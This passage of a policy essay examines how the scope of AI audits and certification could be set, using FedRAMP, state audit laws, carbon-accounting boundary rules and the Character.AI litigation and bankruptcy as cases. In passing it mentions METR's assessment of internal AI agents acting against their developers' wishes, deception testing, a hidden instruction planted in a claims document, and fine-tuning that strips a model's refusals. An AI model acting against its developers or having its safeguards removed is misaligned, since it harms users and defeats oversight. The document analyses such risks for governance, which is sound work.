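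This definition is based on what a system can do, whereas laws usually count the computation used to train it. Counting is easier, but it can miss a model that gets its ability from using more computation each time it answers a question. A performance test, though, would cover few systems if progress at the frontier slowed, because last year's best result would be close to this year's. It could also miss a model trained on biological data that is dangerous in that field but scores too low on general tests to need an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate triggers for particular dangers could catch such a model.

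### FedRAMP's minimum assessment scope

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government agencies, has replaced its "authorization boundary" with a test that a draft described, according to National Law Review, as "simple and reasonable". Under the *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include every information resource (roughly, any system, component or service) that is "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. An earlier version, the *Minimum Assessment Standard*, defined "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

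The provider still identifies and documents these resources itself. But it has to apply FedRAMP's test, so an assessor who finds a missing component can cite the rule instead of arguing about what would be reasonable. The test also saves providers unnecessary work, because they can leave out anything that doesn't affect the data.

FedRAMP first released the rule in May 2025 and launched the current version in June 2026. FedRAMP has two routes to certification, 20x and Rev5. New applicants under 20x have had to follow the rule since 4 July 2026, and new applicants under Rev5 must follow it from 1 January 2027. Providers that are already certified have until their first independent assessment that starts after that date.

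The rule has no separate provision for AI. FedRAMP's consultation *RFC-0010 Scope Interpretation Technical Assistance* (May 2025) asked whether agencies needed more guidance on AI. Without such guidance, the general test applies. If a company stores documents for a federal agency, its components would probably fall inside or outside the scope as follows.

| Component | Could it affect the agency's data? | Treatment |
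|---|---|---|
| Document store | Yes, it holds the data | Included |
| Log-in service | Yes, a fault could let strangers in | Included |
| AI agent that staff use to change the live service's code | Probably, since a bad change could expose the data | Included |
| Another company's AI model that summarises documents | Yes, it reads the data | Documented as a third-party resource |
| AI tool that screens the company's own job applicants | No | Left out |

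The coding agent is the most interesting entry, because it is an internal use of AI that a list of customer products would miss.

The provider must document how and why it uses each relevant third-party resource, and what it does to reduce the possible effects on federal data. A SOC 2 carve-out requires less. FedRAMP's rule would have required the insurer's software company to describe its own protection against the model leaking claims, and the company might then have noticed that it had none. But the supplier may still not receive a full assessment, since the earlier version defined a third-party resource as one "not entirely included" in the assessment.

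An AI safety rule would be harder to scope than FedRAMP, because engineers can trace where an agency's data goes but can't trace harm in the same way. A model could keep a patient's records secure and still recommend the wrong drug. A minimum scope for AI safety would have to name the harms instead, perhaps using the four risk categories, and require a company to include every system likely to contribute to one of those harms. Companies would argue about what counts as "likely", but they would find it hard to argue that an autonomous agent with access to customers' bank accounts fell outside the rule.

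### Pilots in 2026

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he wrote that the institute wasn't trying to become the auditor itself, although it planned some pilots.

One of those pilots tested whether an auditor could evaluate a model without the developer handing over the model or the auditor revealing its questions. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. Both sides approved the code before Google's model and AVERI's encrypted questions went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. Google therefore couldn't train the model on the questions, and AVERI couldn't copy the model.

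That is real progress on the secrecy problem, since Brundage and colleagues had reported in January that earlier trials used only small models that were not in production. But it doesn't help with scope, because even a perfectly sealed test covers only the model the developer submits.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with a much wider scope. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Most outside assessments leave out this internal use, and METR examined it at four competitors over the same month. METR also stated that, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Most AI audits include no such statement. However, the companies took part voluntarily, so a developer with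 something to hide could have declined.

### Laws on auditors and their scope

Illinois has gone further than any other state by making audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The act uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such an audit.

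Under the Illinois law, the audit must assess whether the developer has complied with the law's main safety section. That section requires a published framework for the developer's frontier models, including how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer therefore can't limit the audit to the model that behaves best. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

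But the developer still writes the framework and chooses its danger thresholds. The auditor can check whether the developer followed the framework but has no clear power to demand stricter rules. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but the law doesn't expressly require it to list what the auditor left out.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when it passed two laws about auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The state must also set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

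According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft also covered assessments of AI models against an "advanced safety standard" and would have created a commission on AI standards. Legislators removed the commission and the state standards in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments, which also made clear that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The final laws therefore regulate who may do an audit and let companies decide whether to have one.

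Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that legislators there told a state commission to study how to license auditors, and that a bill could follow in early 2027.

### Objections to wider audits

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely met the $500 million threshold. A start-up with a capable model and no sales would find it much harder to pay, which is a good reason to keep a revenue test or begin with a cheaper audit. Companies may worry more about legal risk. Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, so a developer has a reason to prefer a narrow scope even if the audit is cheap.

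Secrecy is a more serious problem, but other industries manage it. Companies negotiating a merger let a separate team study their confidential files, and Illinois allows developers to make auditors work on site and to restrict their notes. Secure enclaves could protect the model itself.

The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Many people at universities have suitable technical skills but would need training in auditing. If a law required deep audits of every frontier developer before enough auditors were available, the audits would probably be quick and shallow.

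A wide scope can also spread auditors too thinly. If an auditor divided 1,000 hours equally among the invented company's ten systems, the dangerous agent would get 100 hours. Dividing them by expected harm would give the agent 550 hours and each simple tool 50. Weighting by harm is sensible, but the auditor needs a way to estimate the harm without relying on the company's claims.

Auditors also don't need to test every model to learn something about all of them. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, found that governance checks cost the least and stay valid the longest, while model tests give the most direct evidence but cost the most and go out of date the fastest. An auditor could check the release rules for the whole company and save the expensive tests for its riskiest models.

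None of these measures deals with the auditor's incentives. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Accountants elsewhere limit how much of their income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%, but such a limit would be hard to apply with so few frontier developers.

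Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above. This seems worth requiring at lower levels too, since companies that bought carbon assurance after a scandal kept underreporting unless their boards also exercised oversight. A public body or an industry fund could choose the auditor, even if developers supplied the money.

Letting companies certify themselves would avoid the shortage of auditors, but aviation shows the danger. By the time of the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

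### A fixed minimum or a list of exclusions

A certification scheme could require every company to include its most dangerous systems, or it could let companies choose any scope as long as they list the excluded systems beside the badge. Under the second rule, the company with ten AI systems could certify only its safest one if it listed the other nine.

If the badge is worth £100,000, the company gains £90,000 by certifying one simple tool and £20,000 by certifying the agent. Under a fixed minimum scope that includes the agent, the company certifies the agent and still makes a profit. If it only has to list its exclusions, it will certify the agent only when listing the agent would cut the badge's value below £30,000. For that to happen, customers would have to read the list, understand the danger and take most of their extra business elsewhere, which a large bank might do but most consumers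 wouldn't.

The fixed minimum does worse than a free scope if the agent is very expensive to bring up to the standard. If that cost £120,000, the company would lose £20,000 by certifying the agent, so it would give up the badge, and no outsider would check any of its systems. With a free scope, it would still certify a simple tool, and anyone who read the list would learn that the agent was uncertified. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem because the company can't opt out, so a fixed minimum suits a law better than a voluntary standard.

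The two rules also fail in different ways. A fixed minimum depends on how well its drafters predicted where the danger would be, and their definition might not cover a new kind of system. A list of exclusions can cover systems that nobody predicted, but a company can leave a system off the list, and a reader who doesn't know the system exists won't notice the omission.

A scheme can set a minimum scope and leave the rest to the company. FedRAMP sets a minimum but lets providers add material about other products, as long as they separate it clearly and don't present those products as certified. An AI scheme could require companies to include any system likely to cause serious harm, let them choose among the rest, and make them name every system they left out. The auditor would need enough access to check that list against the company's computing records.

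## Carbon boundary rules applied to an AI company

A minimum scope such as FedRAMP's defines which of its systems a company must include. It is less useful when several companies share a system, because someone first has to decide whose system it is. Carbon accountants wrote their boundary rules to settle that question for factories and oil fields. The same question arises for an AI developer with customers, suppliers and shareholdings.

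### One developer under four rules

Suppose a developer trains a language model, and its staff use it to write code. A hospital software firm pays for access to the model and fine-tunes it on the developer's servers to summarise patients' notes. The developer also runs a chatbot, and buys a moderation model from a supplier to screen the chatbot's messages. It owns 30% of a company that makes a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. The app company runs its own copy of one of the developer's older models under a permanent licence.

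The equity share and financial control rules apply to an AI company unchanged, because they depend on who owns or directs a business. The operational control rule has to be adapted. At a power station, whoever can set the operating policies has operational control. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is the ability to change the model or withdraw it from use.

| | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control | Value-chain boundary |
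|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training, and staff use of it | All | All | All | Already in |
| The hospital firm's version | None | None | Shared with the hospital firm | In, as a customer's use |
| The moderation model | None | None | None | In, as a purchase |
| The companion app | 30% | None | None | In, as an investment and a licensee |

All three consolidation rules include staff use of the model. AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't make clear in their public descriptions of their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates whether the certificates cover such use. None of the three rules includes the moderation model, which the developer can stop buying but can't repair, even though the chatbot's safety partly depends on it.

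Two companies can control the hospital firm's version of the model. The developer can retire the underlying model, and the firm can retrain its version or take the product off the market. The GHG Protocol's draft would count only the company with the most control as the controller, which keeps two companies from reporting the same emissions. But if the model invents an allergy in a patient's notes, either company could prevent a repeat, so there is little reason to excuse one of them.

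Both control rules leave out the companion app, which would probably worry a regulator most. If the app company instead used the model over the internet, the developer could correct or withdraw it, so the operational control rule would include it. Handing over a permanent copy puts the app's model outside the developer's boundary and also removes the developer's power to fix it. A developer could do this on purpose, much as a company can lower its Scope 1 total by renting its vans on short leases.

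Equity share includes the app, but only at 30%. An auditor can't apply that fraction to testing a chatbot the way a shareholder can apply it to a plant's emissions. The fraction makes more sense for dividing money, such as the cost of an audit or compensation for someone the app has harmed.

### The dispute over Google and Character.AI

Character.AI makes an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Its ties to Google became the subject of a lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and most of the public detail about them comes from a 2025 order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the order is not a finding of fact.

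According to those allegations, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character.AI. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

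On 2 August 2024 Google and Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology and that both founders would return to Google. Google also gave up its note, and existing investors sold their shares, according to *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (Bloomberg, 2024). *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* (The Decoder) noted that most of the staff stayed at Character.AI and that its general counsel became interim chief executive.

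Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used the app heavily since April 2023. Google replied that it had only a licensing agreement with Character.AI and no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson called the companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had designed or managed the app or any part of it.

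In May 2025 the judge let nearly all the claims go ahead, including two that depended on Google's role as a supplier. One was that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product and doing so made the product defective. The judge wrote that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

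Garcia's other claim was that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. To prove it, she would have to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Supplying routine services that anyone can buy is not substantial assistance, but the judge thought Google's services might qualify because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs. As for knowledge, Google's own researchers had written about the dangers of LaMDA.

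The inference about Google's knowledge is open to doubt, because Google might have believed that somebody had fixed those problems. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to correct them.

The question never reached a verdict. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI had settled multiple lawsuits earlier in the year over harm to teenagers. Google joined the settlement in January. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that other private suits and state investigations against Character.AI were still open in December.

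### What each rule would have assigned to Google

If Google's account of its ownership is right, and the carbon rules had applied to AI, Google would have counted these parts of the Character.AI app:

| Rule | May 2023 to August 2024 | After the August 2024 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Nothing, unless the note gave Google a share of the risks and rewards | Nothing |
| Financial control | Nothing | Nothing |
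| Operational control | Nothing | Nothing |
| Value-chain boundary | The app, as a customer's use of Google's computing and as an investment | The app, for as long as Google supplied its computing |

The note matters because the GHG Protocol's draft on investments treats lenders like shareholders. Under that draft, part of the app would have been in Google's value chain even if Google had not sold Character.AI any chips.

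The 2024 licence would have added nothing, because it let Google use Character.AI's technology but gave it no power over the app. Google now employed the people who had invented the model, which might have given it some practical influence. But Character.AI kept its own management and could replace the model. CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* quotes the company as saying it would have the flexibility to use its own models or outside ones.

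The ownership and control rules therefore support Google's description of the companies as separate, while the value-chain boundary includes the app. The court's tests were closer to the value-chain boundary, since they depended on what Google had supplied and what it knew. But a company can report something in its value chain without being to blame for it. If Google had counted the app, it would have had to describe the risks it knew of and anything it had done about them, which is a much smaller burden than paying damages.

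Garcia alleged something close to scope gaming. In her account, the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, then returned in a deal that left "a shell of a company". The order gives one reason to doubt that Google planned this from the start. Garcia herself alleged that Google encouraged both men to stay in 2021. The result still resembles the sale of a polluting plant to a friendly buyer. A product that Google had judged unsafe to release reached the public through another company, and Google later obtained the technology and its inventors without taking on the app.

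### What happened when the operator ran out of money

Under the ownership and control rules, Character.AI would have been the only one of the two companies that had to answer for the app. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that a bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and partners, who liked the product but consistently thought the company's legal and regulatory problems were too great.

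*A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) argues that Google "gutted" Character.AI when it took the founders and several of their best people. Siegler concedes that the safety problems began before the deal, so the loss of staff can't have caused all of them.

Disney has now made a similar arrangement. It hired Character.AI's previous chief executive in September and agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence. It also took 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Disney would not own or run the app either, so it would count nothing under the ownership and control rules.

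The app itself has a different buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which is backed by an investment firm. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names it as the winning bidder at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. A court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asks for permission to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The buyer could then take over the chatbots without the debts that arose from them, and anyone with an unpaid claim would have to seek payment from what is left of the old company.

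### AI versions of the carbon remedies

Financial control is the preferred approach in the GHG Protocol's draft, which suits investors. Operational control would be a better default for AI safety, because a company that can change or withdraw a model can prevent the next accident. A developer would count every model it can change or withdraw, including those it controls jointly with a customer, and would have to explain any other choice of boundary. It should also list the AI businesses that it partly owns but doesn't run. The companion app would then appear in the report, but the developer wouldn't be fully answerable for it.

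A minimum value-chain boundary would cover the moderation model and the app more directly. It would need a limit, as the Scope 3 categories do. The *Garcia* order suggests one by distinguishing routine services from those a supplier tailors to a customer. The boundary could require a developer to include any model its safeguards depend on, any customer that fine-tunes its model or holds a licensed copy, and any investment in a business built on its technology.

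For the hospital firm, the developer would report what it had tested, which weaknesses it had disclosed, and how it responded to errors the firm found. It wouldn't have to check each patient's summary. The limit could be based on what the developer can see in its own sales and usage records. It should not depend only on what the developer knows, because a company could then shorten its list by avoiding questions.

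Carbon accounting rules also call for companies to explain exclusions, and the draft would make them estimate the emissions they leave out. The AI counterpart is a short hazard assessment of each excluded system. A developer that left out the companion app would have to describe the worst harm the app could plausibly cause, how likely that harm seemed, and who else was checking the app. "We own only 30%" would not be enough, because an ownership share doesn't show how dangerous the app is.

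Restating the baseline would stop a company from improving its safety record by selling its worst product. Suppose a developer runs a companion app itself and reports 40 serious incidents in 2026, 30 of them from the app. If it sells the app at the end of the year and nothing else changes, it will report 10 incidents in 2027. Restating the baseline would remove the app's 30 incidents from the 2026 figure, leaving 10 in both years.

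| | 2026 incidents | 2027 incidents | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, not restated | 40 | 10 | Down 75% |
| Seller, restated | 10 | 10 | No change |
| Buyer with no other products, not restated | 0 | 30 | First incidents appear |
| Buyer with no other products, restated | 30 | 30 | No change |

The buyer's restatement matters more for AI than for carbon, because the buyer can learn from an incident record what to fix. That record should go to the buyer with the app, even if the legal claims do not. Privacy is an obstacle to passing it on. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the Character.AI sale, citing children's sensitive data, and the company has since said that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. That protects the children's conversations but could leave the buyer with little evidence of how the chatbots treated children. A summary of each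 incident, without names or chat logs, would give the buyer most of what it needs.

Anyone drafting such a rule can't yet copy a finished carbon version, because the GHG Protocol left tracking emissions over time to the second phase of its revision.

### Sorting responsibility into three scopes

The scopes already apply to AI's carbon footprint. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (Llopis, 2026) places emissions from AI services that a company buys in that company's Scope 3, under purchased goods and services. The hospital firm would therefore count some of the emissions from the developer's servers.

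The same three labels could classify an AI company's responsibility for harm. Scope 1 would cover the models the company runs and can change, Scope 2 the models it buys to run its own products, and Scope 3 its customers, licensees and investments. A certificate could then be labelled "Scope 1 only", which readers would understand more quickly than a list of product names.

Scope 2 fits an AI company badly. Carbon emissions in this category are fairly easy to report because electricity is much the same whoever sells it and a meter shows how much a company has used, whereas moderation models differ greatly and no meter shows how much danger one has let through. Scope 3 has a worse problem, because the companion app would go there and members of the GHG Protocol's working group said that it gets less scrutiny than the other scopes.

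### Why risks do not add up like tonnes

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever its source, but the danger of an AI model depends on the system around it. Suppose the developer's chatbot writes a harmful message in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the moderation model misses 1 in 20 harmful messages when tested separately. In a million conversations, the chatbot writes 1,000 harmful messages, and 50 get through if the moderation model misses them at the same rate. But if both models learned from similar data, the moderation model may miss the same messages that the chatbot gets wrong, and as many as 1,000 could get through. Separate reports on the two models could give the same error rates in both cases.

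Expected harms can be added once someone has estimated each in its real setting, as in the example of the company with ten systems. But those estimates have to change whenever the company connects its systems differently, whereas a factory's emissions don't rise when the factory next door installs a new boiler.

Harm can also be far more concentrated than emissions are, which makes a 5% exclusion threshold dangerous. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a month, 95 million for office tasks and 5 million in a companion app. Office tasks cause one serious harm per 5 million conversations, and the app causes one per 10,000.

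| | Conversations | Serious harms | Share of conversations | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 95 million | 19 | 95% | 4% |
| Companion app | 5 million | 500 | 5% | 96% |

If the developer could leave out 5% of its conversations, it could leave out 96% of the harm. A threshold based on expected harm would prevent this, but it would depend on estimates that are especially poor for rare disasters. Suppose everyday harms come to 500 units a year and one model might cause an accident worth a million units. If the chance of the accident is one in a million a year, it adds 1 unit, or 0.2% of the total, and the developer may exclude the model. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds 100 units, or 17%, and the developer must include the model. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to choose between those odds with much confidence, and the developer would make the estimate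 itself. A safer rule would require the developer to include any system that could plausibly cause a disaster, however unlikely.

The examples also rely on a unit of harm that does not exist. Carbon accountants can convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent with an agreed multiplier, but there is no agreed number of leaked medical records that equals one death. Even with a unit, estimates can be poor. Llopis finds that one common method overestimates emissions from AI services by a factor of 10 to 40. AI companies could report each type of harm separately, with its own minimum scope, without calculating a total. Investors would lose the single comparable figure that makes carbon reports attractive to them, but an invented total would mislead them.

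### When overlapping responsibility helps

Double counting makes a carbon total inaccurate, but counting an AI system under two companies can make it safer, because both test it. Suppose the developer's tests and the hospital firm's tests would each miss a dangerous flaw one time in five. If the two sets of tests fail independently, both miss it only one time in 25. A rule that assigned the model to just one company to avoid double counting would remove the second check.

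Scope 3 is a partial precedent, because it lets two companies count the same tonne of emissions when both could reduce it. In safety work, however, each company may skip a test because it expects the other to do it, as happened with the hidden instruction in the insurer's claims document. Overlap therefore helps only if each company has a named task and reports whether it has done it.

### Models that leave their developer's control

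A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, lets anyone download and run a copy. It can't change or withdraw those copies, usually owns no share of the businesses that use them, and may not know who those businesses are. Ownership and control rules would therefore leave the copies out, and a value-chain boundary based on sales records would miss most of them.

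Character.AI's later history shows how this could affect a real product. The company cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relied on 404 Media's account of a court declaration. The developers of those models could have supplied a central part of a companion app without dealing with Character.AI.

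An operational control rule could reward developers for publishing weights, since publication would reduce the number of models they are responsible for. That would be a poor reason to publish, though there are good ones, such as letting outside researchers study the model.

An oil company faces a similar problem in carbon accounting when it sells petrol. It can't control what drivers do with the petrol, so it counts the expected emissions in the year of the sale. A developer could likewise assess the likely uses of an open-weight model before release, while it can still change or withhold the model. The forecast would be much less certain, because a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine, while a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The developer would have to assume that somebody will do this, and assess how dangerous the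 model would then be.
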